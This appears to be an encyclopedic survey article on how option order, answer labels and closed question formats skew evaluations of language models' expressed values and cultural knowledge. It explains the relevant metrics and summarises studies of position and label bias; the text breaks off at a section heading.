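# Positional bias and the limits of multiple-choice and yes/no questions in evaluating language models' values and cultural knowledge

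## How language models are questioned about values and culture

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text one small piece at a time, and a chatbot is such a program further trained to answer people. Researchers want to know which opinions and priorities its answers express, and how much it knows about the customs of different countries. Most of them give the model survey questions that social scientists wrote for people, record which answers it picks, and compare these with the answers of human respondents. But the model's answer can change when only the form of the question changes, such as the order of the options, their labels, a yes/no wording or the lack of a neutral answer. The resulting score then reflects the form of the questions as well as the model.

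In the first item of the World Values Survey, a long-running academic study of what people around the world believe, the interviewer asks how important family is in the respondent's life and offers four answers: very important, rather important, not very important, and not at all important. A researcher can put the same matter to a language model in at least four ways. For multiple choice, the researcher labels the four answers, say A to D. For an agree/disagree version, the researcher rewrites the question as a statement, such as "Family is very important in life", and offers degrees of agreement. A yes/no version could be "Is family important in life?" For free text, the researcher asks what place family should have in a person's life and offers no answers.

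These versions collect different information. "Yes" covers both "very important" and "rather important". The agree/disagree statement presents one position before the model answers. The first three versions have a closed format, which fixes the possible answers in advance. The fourth is open-ended evaluation, in which the model can give an answer that no list contains, such as that it depends on the family. Someone must then score the text, which introduces other errors.

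### Value questions and knowledge questions

The family item is a value question, which asks for an opinion or a priority and has no correct answer. The survey's interviewers must tell respondents this. Knowledge questions have an answer key. The same questionnaire contains three of them, including one that asks whether the International Monetary Fund is headquartered in Washington, London or Geneva. Tests of cultural knowledge also use an answer key, and their questions are about a culture's facts or customs.

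An answer key also helps researchers find faults in a test. If a model always picks the first option on a four-option knowledge test with the correct answers spread evenly over the four positions, it gets 25% right, no better than guessing, and the researcher can see that something is wrong. The first six items of the World Values Survey, on the importance of family, friends, leisure time, politics, work and religion, have no correct answers, and all list "very important" first. The same model would appear to consider all six very important. Because a person could plausibly answer this way, the researcher would not notice the problem without reversing the options and asking again.

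Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared three sets of questions that have answer keys with three sets of value questions. They varied the wording, layout, labels and option order, and gave every variant to models from four families. For each item they computed the share of variants that produced the item's most common answer. This share averaged 0.849 for the questions with a key and 0.787 for the value questions. The gap is moderate, and the missing key may not be the whole cause, because the sets also differ in wording and scale. If a model gives two different answers to a knowledge question, at least one of them is wrong, but for a value question Kamal and colleagues could conclude only that the model was inconsistent.

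### The instruments

Four questionnaires and datasets recur in this research. The World Values Survey is the broadest. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the survey's latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each and more than 50 translations. Its questions use several closed formats. Some offer four degrees of agreement with no neutral option, while others offer five, including a neutral one. Questions about belief in God or hell are yes/no, and respondents rate how justifiable divorce or tax cheating is on a scale from 1 to 10. Interviewers never read "don't know" aloud and record it only if the respondent brings it up.

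*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset that adapts survey questions for language models. The dataset combines 2,203 questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey with the answers people gave in each country. The adapted questions do not always match the originals exactly. In the paper's example about jobs and immigrants, "Don't know" is listed as a sixth option beside the five that interviewers read out. GlobalOpinionQA follows the example of OpinionQA, which was introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) and uses 1,498 Pew questions to compare models with 60 demographic groups in the United States.

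The Values Survey Module comes from Geert Hofstede, a researcher who described national cultures by a handful of dimensions. Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) has 24 questions on five-point scales, apart from those about the respondent's background. Four questions feed each of six dimensions: individualism, power distance, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. Power distance, the degree to which people expect and accept unequal power, shows how the scoring works. With the item weights that Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, list, it comes to

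power distance = 35 × (m07 − m02) + 25 × (m20 − m23) + a constant,

where m07 is a country's mean answer to question 7, and so on. The four questions concern being consulted by one's boss, having a boss one can respect, how often subordinates fear to contradict the boss, and whether nobody should have two bosses. When a model takes the place of a country, a single answer that slips by one step on question 7 moves the result by 35 points.

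The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire about politics. It has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral one (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*). A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian, so researchers need no survey data for comparison. Researchers still use the test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that the test's fixed choices miss much of what open-ended answers would contain, but defends it as a consistent and tractable basis for large comparisons.

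Closed formats are appealing largely because they are convenient. Santurkar and colleagues point out that experts have already worded the survey questions, thousands of people have answered them, and a multiple-choice item fits easily into a prompt. Durmus and colleagues add that researchers can score such answers objectively. Researchers can also collect them very cheaply. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) put 68 items to fourteen models for each of 100 respondent profiles and collected 95,200 answers for $1.27. Libovický (2026) tabulates 25 survey studies in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, and 22 of them asked the model for a category or a number.

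### Three ways to read an answer

Researchers can ask the same question with the same options and still obtain the model's answer in different ways. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes three methods for turning a model's output into a probability for each option.

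The quickest method looks only at the label. The researcher stops the model just after the question and takes the raw score lᵢ, called a logit, that it assigns to each label such as "A" or "B". The probability of option i is

pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ),

where the sum runs over the labels alone. Everything else the model might have written drops out of the calculation. If it gives "A" a probability of 0.03, "B" 0.01, the other labels nothing, and nearly all the rest to "I", the start of "I have no personal opinions", the formula reports 75% for A and 25% for B. There is a technical trap as well. Many models store "A" with a space before it as a separate token, and Shen and colleagues found that reading the wrong one could change more than half of the chosen answers.

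A second method uses the whole answer sequence, for example "A. Very important". Its perplexity measures how unlikely the model finds the sequence. For an answer of T tokens w₁ to w_T,

PPLᵢ = exp( −(1/T) × Σₜ log P(wₜ | question, earlier answer tokens) ),

pᵢ = (1/PPLᵢ) / Σⱼ (1/PPLⱼ).

The inverse of the perplexity is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so dividing by T keeps an answer's length from determining the result. When each answer is one token long, the method gives the same relative weights as the label method.

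In the third method the model writes its reply, and a program or a person finds the chosen option in the text. Over N replies,

pᵢ = (nᵢ + u/k) / N,

where nᵢ counts the replies that choose option i, k is the number of options, and u counts the replies with no usable choice, which Shen and colleagues share out equally. This is closest to what a user sees, but it needs many replies. By their calculation, an option with a 10% probability has an 81% chance of never appearing in five replies at a common sampling setting.

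These methods can give very different scores or answers for the same model. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, by the AI company Hugging Face, examines why one model's published result on MMLU, a large multiple-choice knowledge test, differed from the company's own. It reports that LLaMA-65B scored 0.636 by label, 0.637 by generated text and 0.488 by whole sequence, with only small differences between the prompts. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compares label probabilities with written replies on opinion questions. The two differed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% of the time for the largest. Part of this came from refusals and from openings such as "Sure", which push the label away from the first position. Those models are now old, but the same problem applies to any chatbot that does not start its reply with the label.

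Partly for such reasons, evaluators moved towards generated text. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reports this change for one widely used set of tests. The makers of closed models also do not always disclose token probabilities. Probabilities came back into use in autumn 2026 with "decision models", a new class of language model that writes no text and returns a probability for each point of a rating scale. All fourteen systems in Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's survey test are of this kind. A researcher who wants one answer per question must still choose among the rounded average, the most probable point and a random draw.

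### Scoring similarity to a population

Once the model's answers form a distribution over the options, the researcher can compare it with the distribution of human answers. The usual score is

similarity = 1 − EMD / (number of options − 1).

Earth mover's distance (EMD), also called the Wasserstein distance, is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving all the answers by one step counts as 1. For options in a fixed order, it is the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' cumulative shares at each option. A similarity score of 1 means that the distributions are identical, and 0 means that they sit at opposite ends of the scale.

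IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), a catalogue of the survey's data files, gives real answers to the family item. In Czechia in 2022, 79.2% of respondents chose "very important", 16.2% "rather", 3.7% "not very" and 0.9% "not at all". The running totals are 79.2, 95.4 and 99.1%, compared with 25, 50 and 75% for a model that spreads its answers evenly. The differences of 0.542, 0.454 and 0.241 add up to 1.237. Dividing this sum by 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.59. The table adds two other imaginary models and IHSN's figures for Iraq in 2018.

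| Compared with Czechia | Very | Rather | Not very | Not at all | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Iraq | 97.3% | 2.3% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Model that always answers "very important" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.91 |
| Model that spreads its answers evenly | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.59 |
| Model that always answers "not at all important" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.09 |

A model that always picks the first option would score 0.91 with the options in their usual order and 0.09 with the order reversed. A real population scores only slightly above 0.91. A high score on one item is therefore weak evidence about the model, so researchers average over many items.

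Santurkar and colleagues chose this distance because it accounts for the order of the options. If everyone in a country answers "very important", a model that always answers "rather important" scores 0.67 and one that always answers "not at all important" scores 0. Durmus and colleagues used 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores order and, on its usual 0-to-1 scale, gives both models 0, so scores from the two studies are not comparable.

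A model's measured values also depend on how it generates its reply. Libovický compared average answers by their mean squared difference, which is 0.009 between the United States and Britain and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. One model of the Mistral family, asked to reason before answering, differed from the American public by 0.022 when Libovický sampled its replies, resembling a Western country. When it always took the most probable next token, the difference was 0.188, larger than that between Germany and Iran.

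### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it or makes a trivial change to it. A common measure of reliability is the mismatch rate, the share of questions on which the model's chosen answer changes when only the format changes. Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what the researcher intends to measure.

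Shen and colleagues show that a method can be perfectly reliable yet uninformative, using one that gives every option the same probability. Reordering or relabelling the options, or rewording the instruction, does not change its output, but neither does switching the question from family to religion or terrorism. The similarity score does not reveal this problem, since the method scores 0.59 against the Czech answers and would score 0.83 against a population split equally between the two middle options. Stability alone is therefore weak evidence that a model holds a value. Shen and colleagues also checked whether answers moved towards a country's survey results when the prompt named that country, and whether they matched the model's ratings of concrete actions, such as taking one's elderly parents-in-law into the home.

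Close agreement with human averages is not enough for validity either. Libovický also compared the correlations between answers, since people who give one answer tend to give certain others. The Mistral setting that came so close to the American averages had a pattern of correlations 1.62 away from the American one, while no two of the human populations were more than 0.95 apart. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, who studied whether models can stand in for survey respondents, call artificial answers valid for a use if they support the same interpretations as human answers. All fourteen decision models predicted individual respondents' answers less well than the answer frequencies of other respondents did.

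Some questionnaires are unreliable even when people answer them. Gerlach and Eriksson gave three scales of the Values Survey Module to 22,863 people in 57 countries. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a scale's questions vary together, should by convention exceed 0.70, but it was 0.04 for individualism, 0.31 for indulgence and −0.71 for power distance. The resulting country scores correlated only weakly with Hofstede's, at 0.17 to 0.28. Most of the respondents were students, but nationally representative samples would have to produce very different figures for the scales to be reliable. Even if a model answered the four power distance questions identically every time, the meaning of its score would still be in doubt.

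## Position bias and label bias in multiple-choice answers

A model may change its answer if the options appear in a different order. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example from a school science test. The researchers asked Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, which type of energy a radiator gives off. Options A to D were heat, light, solar and electrical, and the model correctly picked A. When the researchers rotated the options so that A stood for electrical, solar and light in turn, the model still picked A every time.

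Two tendencies could produce this. Position bias is a tendency to pick an option because of its place in the list, in this case the first. Label bias is a tendency to pick an option because of its label, in this case the letter A. It is also called token bias, because the label is a token that the model outputs. Together, the two are called selection bias. An ordinary multiple-choice question cannot separate them, because A always comes first and B second. Rotating the options does not separate them either, because it moves the contents but leaves the letters in place. The difference matters because changing the labels can only reduce label bias.

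Survey respondents show a related effect. According to the summary in *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), people who read a list of answers lean towards the early ones (primacy), while people who hear it lean towards the late ones (recency). Some survey researchers argue that primacy makes little practical difference in self-report questionnaires. In people, whether the options are read or heard at least predicts the direction of the effect, whereas language models lean in different directions even though they all receive the options as text.

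### Separating labels from positions

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, measured selection bias in 20 models on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and the school science test ARC-Challenge. In one experiment they moved every correct answer in MMLU to the same position. llama-30B scored 53.1% with the correct answers in their original places, 68.2% with them all at A and 41.2% with them all at D. gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, did best with the correct answers at C (74.2%) and worst at D (60.9%), while falcon-inst-40B did best at D. Moving every correct answer to A turned llama-30B's 14-point deficit against gpt-3.5-turbo into a 3-point lead.

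Some language models favor certain answer letters. On 1,000 questions with the correct answers spread equally over the four letters, llama-30B picked A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. gpt-3.5-turbo picked C most often, at 32.3%.

To express such leanings in one number, Zheng and colleagues used the standard deviation of recalls. The recall rⱼ of label j is the share of questions with the correct answer at j that the model gets right. With n labels and an average recall r̄,

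standard deviation of recalls = √( (1/n) × Σⱼ (rⱼ − r̄)² ).

A model without selection bias would be equally accurate whichever label the correct answer had, and would score about 0. Llama-30B's accuracy was 68.2% with every correct answer at A, 54.1% at B, 50.1% at C and 41.2% at D, which gives a score of 9.7 points.

Zheng and colleagues then changed the labels to find the cause. They shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom. Each letter then appears in every position, so any unevenness between letters has to come from the letters themselves. Separately, they removed the letters and had the model give the text of its chosen option, so any remaining unevenness has to come from the positions. The table shows the results for gpt-3.5-turbo, with the standard deviation in percentage points and accuracy in per cent.

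| Labels | MMLU: standard deviation | MMLU: accuracy | ARC: standard deviation | ARC: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D in order | 5.5 | 67.2 | 3.3 | 84.3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 in order | 3.8 | 65.8 | 2.1 | 82.3 |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9 | 3.7 | 80.3 |
| No labels | 1.0 | 66.7 | 0.6 | 84.9 |

Zheng and colleagues concluded that label bias was the main cause, because shuffling the letters removed little of the unevenness and dropping them reduced it substantially. If position had been the main cause, the results would have been reversed. Telling the model that the options were in random order did not help (6.1 on MMLU).

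This conclusion is less secure than it looks from the table. Without labels, the model has to write out an option instead of a single letter, and part of the improvement may come from that change. Unlike gpt-3.5-turbo, llama-30B and falcon-40B still had a pronounced bias without labels. In two Llama 2 models the bias rose slightly on MMLU and ARC, perhaps because label bias and position bias had been partly cancelling each other. Zheng and colleagues describe position bias as present but irregular, depending on the model and the test.

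### Measuring the bias without an answer key

The standard deviation of recalls cannot measure bias on value questions, because recall requires a correct answer. Counting how often the model picks each letter is not enough to show bias, since a model that often picks A may hold the opinions listed under A.

Ok and colleagues found a way round this. They ask each question once per rotation, so that every option appears once at every position. If the model sticks to one option throughout, its answers fall once on each letter and add nothing to any imbalance. Only the questions on which the choice changes can make the letters uneven. It follows, as exact arithmetic, that

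standard deviation of the letters' shares = flip rate × positional skew.

The flip rate is the share of questions whose chosen option changes at least once across the rotations, so it is a mismatch rate for option order. The positional skew is the standard deviation of the shares of answers that each letter receives, calculated only on the questions whose chosen option changed. Neither measure requires an answer key, though Ok and colleagues used them only on tests that have one.

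The two factors measure different things. A model that flips on 40% of questions with a skew of 0.05 has the same overall figure, 0.02, as a model that flips on 10% with a skew of 0.20, but the first model's answer to any given question is four times as likely to depend on the order.

### Why weak preferences flip

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a simple account of how selection bias combines with the model's view of the options. They assume that

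P(label i) = prior(label i) × preference(option shown at i) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The prior is the model's leaning towards a label whatever option it carries. It includes position bias too, since label and place go together in an ordinary question. The preference is what the model would choose on content alone. PriDe, their correction method, estimates the prior and divides it out.

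Suppose a question has two options and the model's prior is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. On content alone, it prefers one option by 0.55 to 0.45. When this option comes first, its probability is

(0.6 × 0.55) / (0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45) = 0.33 / 0.51 = 0.65.

When it comes second, its probability is

(0.4 × 0.55) / (0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.45) = 0.22 / 0.49 = 0.45.

Suppose a model has a prior of 0.6 for the first position and 0.4 for the second, and c is its preference for the favoured option. That option wins from second place only if 0.4 × c is greater than 0.6 × (1 − c), that is, if c is above 0.6. If c is below 0.6, the model picks its preferred option when it comes first and the other option when the order is reversed. With a preference of 0.9 to 0.1, the preferred option's probability is 0.93 when it comes first and 0.86 when it comes second, so the choice stays the same.

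Position and label bias are therefore most likely to change a model's answer when its preference is weak. Value questions probably elicit many weak preferences, since several answers can be defensible and neighbouring points on a scale, such as "very" and "rather" important, differ only in degree. If the model strongly favours one answer to a value question, the biases should be no more likely to change it than to change the answer to an easy knowledge question.

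This prediction agrees with an early conjecture. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, reordered the options in five tests for GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT. They used the correct answers to find the orders that helped or hurt most on each question. Depending on the order, GPT-4's accuracy on abstract algebra, normally 57%, ranged from 27 to 80%. On a logic test where it normally scored 92.3%, the range was only 84.2 to 97.3%. They conjectured that an answer flips only when the model is unsure between its top two or three choices and the order favours one of them.

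Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had only indirect evidence for the uncertainty, because neither model provided a measure of its confidence. The range was wider on tests where the models made more errors, and more than 60% of the questions whose answers flipped for GPT-4 also flipped for InstructGPT. In many of these, the leading options were near-synonyms, such as "overpriced" and "expensive". When asked whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models answered yes for over 94% of the questions that flipped. This is weak evidence by itself, because a model that tends to answer yes would produce the same result.

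Ok and colleagues tested this idea directly using the probabilities of 41 open models on 12 tests. For each question, they measured the gap in probability between the top two options in the original order. When a question whose answer flipped under reordering was compared with one whose answer did not, the first had the smaller gap about 85% of the time. The figure was still 76% among questions that the model got wrong in every order, so difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Open models therefore flip mostly where two options are nearly tied. None of these studies tested value questions, but the mechanism does not depend on an answer being correct.

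The formula explains less well which questions flip. If one fixed prior caused the flips, dividing it out would stop most of them. When Ok and colleagues divided it out, 3.5% of questions stopped flipping and 2.7% started. The changing answers did lean towards the letters the prior favoured, so the prior predicts the direction of the bias. The remaining flips may come from biases that vary from question to question, as Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had supposed, or from errors in estimating the prior. Ok and colleagues did not distinguish between these explanations.

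### Causes inside the network

Zheng and colleagues found little sign that models favor certain letters simply because those letters are more often the correct answer in the training data. Models of different sizes from the same family, trained on the same data, did not share a pattern of bias.

In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied how two small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, arrive at an answer letter. They trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a piece of information from the network's internal activity at a given point in the text. At the line break after the last option, a probe could already predict which option the model would choose. At the word "Answer", just before the model replies, probes could read this information only in the later layers.

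Wong and colleagues then randomly reassigned the letters while leaving the options in place. Activity at the line break still indicated the winning option's position but not its new letter, while activity just before the reply indicated the new letter but not the position. They conclude that the model first selects an option by its content and then binds it to a letter. Experiments in which they altered the activity directly further supported this conclusion.

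Selection bias could therefore arise at two stages, with position bias acting while the model compares the options and label bias acting while it converts its choice into a letter. This is an inference, because Wong and colleagues studied how models answer correctly and used questions with clear answers, some as easy as naming a colour the prompt had just mentioned. They did find that both models represent the first option differently from the rest, possibly because there is nothing yet to compare it with. They also found that the Llama model represents the labels mainly by their place in the list, while Qwen3-8B combines place with alphabetical order. In models like Qwen3-8B, label bias and position bias may not be clearly separable.

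Position bias can also arise when the options have no letters. *Maya a1* (Khan and L, 2026) examined Laya, a decision model that writes no text and scores each option at a marker in front of it. When 951 questions were presented with their options in several orders, 25.8% of the answers changed. The rate was 54% in the third of questions where the model was least confident, 16% in the middle third and 8% in the most confident third. The weak-preference account predicts this pattern, which appears here in a very different kind of model. Another language model supplied the answer key, but the share of answers that changed does not depend on it.

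Khan and L traced the bias to how Laya reads the options. The part of the network that scores the options has no information about their order, so position can only affect the answer earlier, where the network reads the options as one long sequence. When they retrained the model on 2,818 examples, the flip rate fell to 11.4% with the options always in the same order and to 7.2% with the options shuffled. Retraining it with a layout that gives all the options the same position numbers and stops them from influencing one another reduced the flip rate to 0.5%. Chatbots also read options in sequence, but the size of the effect in one small model is weak evidence of its size in chatbots.

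Solved examples in the prompt can also introduce bias, because the positions of their correct answers can form a pattern. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) tested this with 1,000 questions made of random words, each with four random options, one of them arbitrarily marked correct. No model can know the answers, so accuracy should be 25%. When the correct option had the same letter in the five examples as in the question, some of the 13 open models scored above 95%, and none averaged below 40%. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, referred to the examples' answers in its written reasoning. When Nowak and colleagues replaced the letters with dashes and required the full text of the answer, the scores fell sharply, several of them nearly to 25%. A value survey with solved examples in the prompt would run the same risk, and the bias would be harder to detect because there is no answer key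 to check against.

### The bias in models of 2025 and 2026

The swings that Zheng and colleagues measured in 2023 have become much smaller in the best models, at least in English. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) again moved all the correct answers in MMLU to one position. The difference between the best and worst positions had been 13.3 points for gpt-3.5-turbo, but was 3.6 points for GPT-5.2. The table gives this difference in percentage points for seven of their eight models, all without an extended reasoning mode. The English results compare direct answers with answers after the instruction "Let's think step by step". The results for other languages all use this instruction.

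| Model | English, direct | English, step by step | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
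| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less bias. The figures for direct answers support this only loosely, since Qwen3-235B has nearly twice the difference of Qwen3-8B. Answering step by step in English had a clearer effect, bringing all seven models to about 5 points or below, whereas in 2023 the same instruction had done little for gpt-3.5-turbo. Some models that are steady in English still vary widely in other languages. GPT-5.2 varies by 20.8 points in Chinese and Qwen3-32B by 29.5 in Arabic. Researchers who compare a model's values across languages could therefore mistake a difference in selection bias for a difference in values.

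Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, appear to do better still. Li and colleagues call them "nearly immune" to position bias, but their multiple-choice test included only two models with reasoning switched on, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. Reasoning made DeepSeek-V3.2 steadier, while DeepSeek-V4 had little bias to begin with. Results are less favourable in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), which examines where models put the correct answer when they write multiple-choice questions. Reasoning versions spread the correct answers more evenly than the ordinary versions, but DeepSeek-Reasoner was still among the strongly biased models.

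Smaller open models still show large effects. Ok and colleagues tested 41 of them, with up to 72 billion parameters. On tests with at least three options, moving the correct answers from the worst letter to the best one raised accuracy by an average of 16.7 points. For 15.4% of model pairs, the order of the options determined which model scored higher.

The newest closed models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the share of answers that change when the options are reordered means little without the share that change when the prompt is simply repeated. Ok and colleagues measured both for three OpenAI models on 535 English MMLU questions, comparing two calls in each case. For two of the models, reordering added no measurable change beyond that seen on repetition. With gpt-6.1-sol, 1.7% of answers changed on repetition and 1.6% on reordering, and with gpt-5.6-terra the figures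 were 6.2% and 6.7%. Only gpt-6-luna changed its answers clearly more often on reordering, at 21.0% against 16.8% on repetition. None of the three detectably favoured a particular letter.

The way a test is built can also make its totals look stable. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues, 2025) found that some models avoided option D on a test for teachers, though the design did not separate the effect of the letter from that of the last position. The models' ordinary scores were still very close to the average over all four positions because the correct answers were spread about equally over the letters. The bias would not average out this way in a value survey whose scales all start with the same answer.

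A model's overall score may stay nearly the same when the options are reordered, even if many of its individual answers change. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, tested a version of Qwen3.8-27B with additional training in Korean, including safety training. Han gave the model 1,402 questions, each in all three rotations of its options. Each question describes a situation involving members of social groups and asks something the description does not settle, so the right answer is "unknown". On 7.8% of the questions, the position of the options alone decided whether the model answered "unknown" or named someone. It chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when that option came first and slightly over 95% when it came second or third. Yet the overall rate from a single fixed rotation differed from the average over all rotations by only 0.21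 points.

Even a small shift in the total can change a decision that depends on it. Han had set a pass mark in advance, requiring the model to answer "unknown" at least 93% of the time. On the full set of 8,139 questions, ten random assignments of option order gave rates between 92.60% and 93.16%. The same model failed under eight of them and passed under two.

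## How much answer order changes measured values

Researchers measure order effects on value questions by comparing a model's answers under two different answer orders. They use three main measures, and the same change can look serious by one measure and minor by another.

### Measuring a change without a correct answer

The researcher first converts each chosen letter back to the text of the option it labeled. If "very important" moves from A to D and the model switches from A to D, its answer has not changed.

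If a model's most probable answer changes on three questions out of ten when the answer order changes, the mismatch rate is 30%. This rate doesn't measure how far each answer moved or how sure the model was.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the whole distribution of answers. For two distributions P and Q, with mᵢ as the average of pᵢ and qᵢ,

JSD = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ).

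The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no option in common. Shen and colleagues give the example of a model that splits its answers 10% to 90% under one order and 40% to 60% under the other. The favoured option stays the same, so the mismatch rate does not reflect the change, while the divergence is 0.09. Conversely, a model that moves from a 51% to 49% split to a 49% to 51% split counts as a mismatch, although the divergence is only 0.0003. The divergence also does not account for how far apart the options are on a scale.

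The mean shift does take distance into account. The researcher converts every answer to a scale from 0 to 1,

converted answer = (answer − lowest point) / (highest point − lowest point),

averages over all questions and subtracts one order's average from the other's. On a four-point scale, one step is worth 0.33. Suppose that a model's answer moves by one step on four questions out of ten. The mismatch rate is 40% whichever way the answers move. If all four move in the same direction, the mean shifts by 4 × 0.33 / 10 = 0.13. If two move up and two move down, it does not shift at all.

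Results from real models can diverge in the same way. *The Generation Gap* (2024) reports that eight prompts produced conflicting answers on 56.3% of 249 World Values Survey questions. On 95.5% of the questions, however, more than half of the answers fell on a single option or its neighbours. This condition is easy to meet on a four-point scale, where an option and its neighbours make up at least half the list, but the result does suggest that many of the conflicts were small.

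### Format shifts compared with differences between countries

A mean shift of 0.1 is hard to judge without a comparison. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared such shifts with the differences between countries. They put 180 four-point questions from GlobalOpinionQA to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, all leading models at the time. In one test they reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important". In the other they asked for either the number alone or the full text of the answer. They ran each query three times at a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's replies.

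All five models changed their answers significantly. Khan and colleagues report that differences between the 15 countries in the data have a standard deviation of 0.114 on the 0-to-1 scale. This is about a third of a step on a four-point scale, the average shift when a model moves one step in the same direction on roughly every third question. Changes in format often shifted the models' answers by more than this standard deviation.

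If a study finds a model's average answer to be 0.1 closer to Japan's than to Brazil's, a different number order or reply format could have produced that gap, so the finding is weak until it holds in both formats. Format does not necessarily outweigh every cultural difference, because 0.114 is a single standard deviation and some countries are much further apart. The square roots of Libovický's mean squared differences, which come from other questions, give a rough typical difference per question of just under 0.10 between the United States and Britain and 0.26 between Germany and Iran.

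Reversing the answers also changes what each number means. A model that associates 1 with "very important" could therefore give the wrong number without any positional bias. The size of the shifts is also somewhat uncertain, because the paper's formula multiplies each format's average by that format's share of the answers before subtracting. If the formula was applied literally and each format had half the answers, the reported shifts are half the real difference.

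Khan and colleagues also tested preferences that a model expresses indirectly. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters for technology jobs, each in two contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, to produce 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. They then asked the five models which applicant they preferred. They varied whether the models rated the two letters together or separately, whether the scale had four, five or six points, whether the models took the role of hiring manager, job applicant or career coach, and whether they gave reasons before the rating. The table shows the effect sizes, with an asterisk where the probability of such an effect arising by chance was below 1%.

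| Dimension | Together or separately | Points on the scale | Role | Reasons or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.043 | 0.069* | 0.293* | 0.178 |
| Indulgence | 0.168* | 0.088* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
| Long-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067* | 0.367* | 0.770* |
| Masculinity | 0.076* | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| Power distance | 0.025 | 0.046* | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102* | 0.043 | 0.338* | 0.298 |

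The columns are only roughly comparable, because Khan and colleagues used one formula for changes with two versions and another for changes with three. Even so, changing the number of points on the scale, which is the change closest to pure format, had small effects throughout. Asking for reasons and changing the model's role had the largest effects, but these changes are less trivial. A model that writes out reasons may weigh the letters differently, and a career coach might look for other qualities than a hiring manager, although Khan and colleagues chose the roles on the assumption that this should not matter. None of the four changes reverses a list of options, so the test shows that format can also affect indirect preferences, but it does not measure the effect of order on them. Khan and colleagues do not regard such evaluations as fundamentally invalid, and they allow that a model's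 preferences may be stable in particular circumstances.

### Order and labels in the World Values Survey

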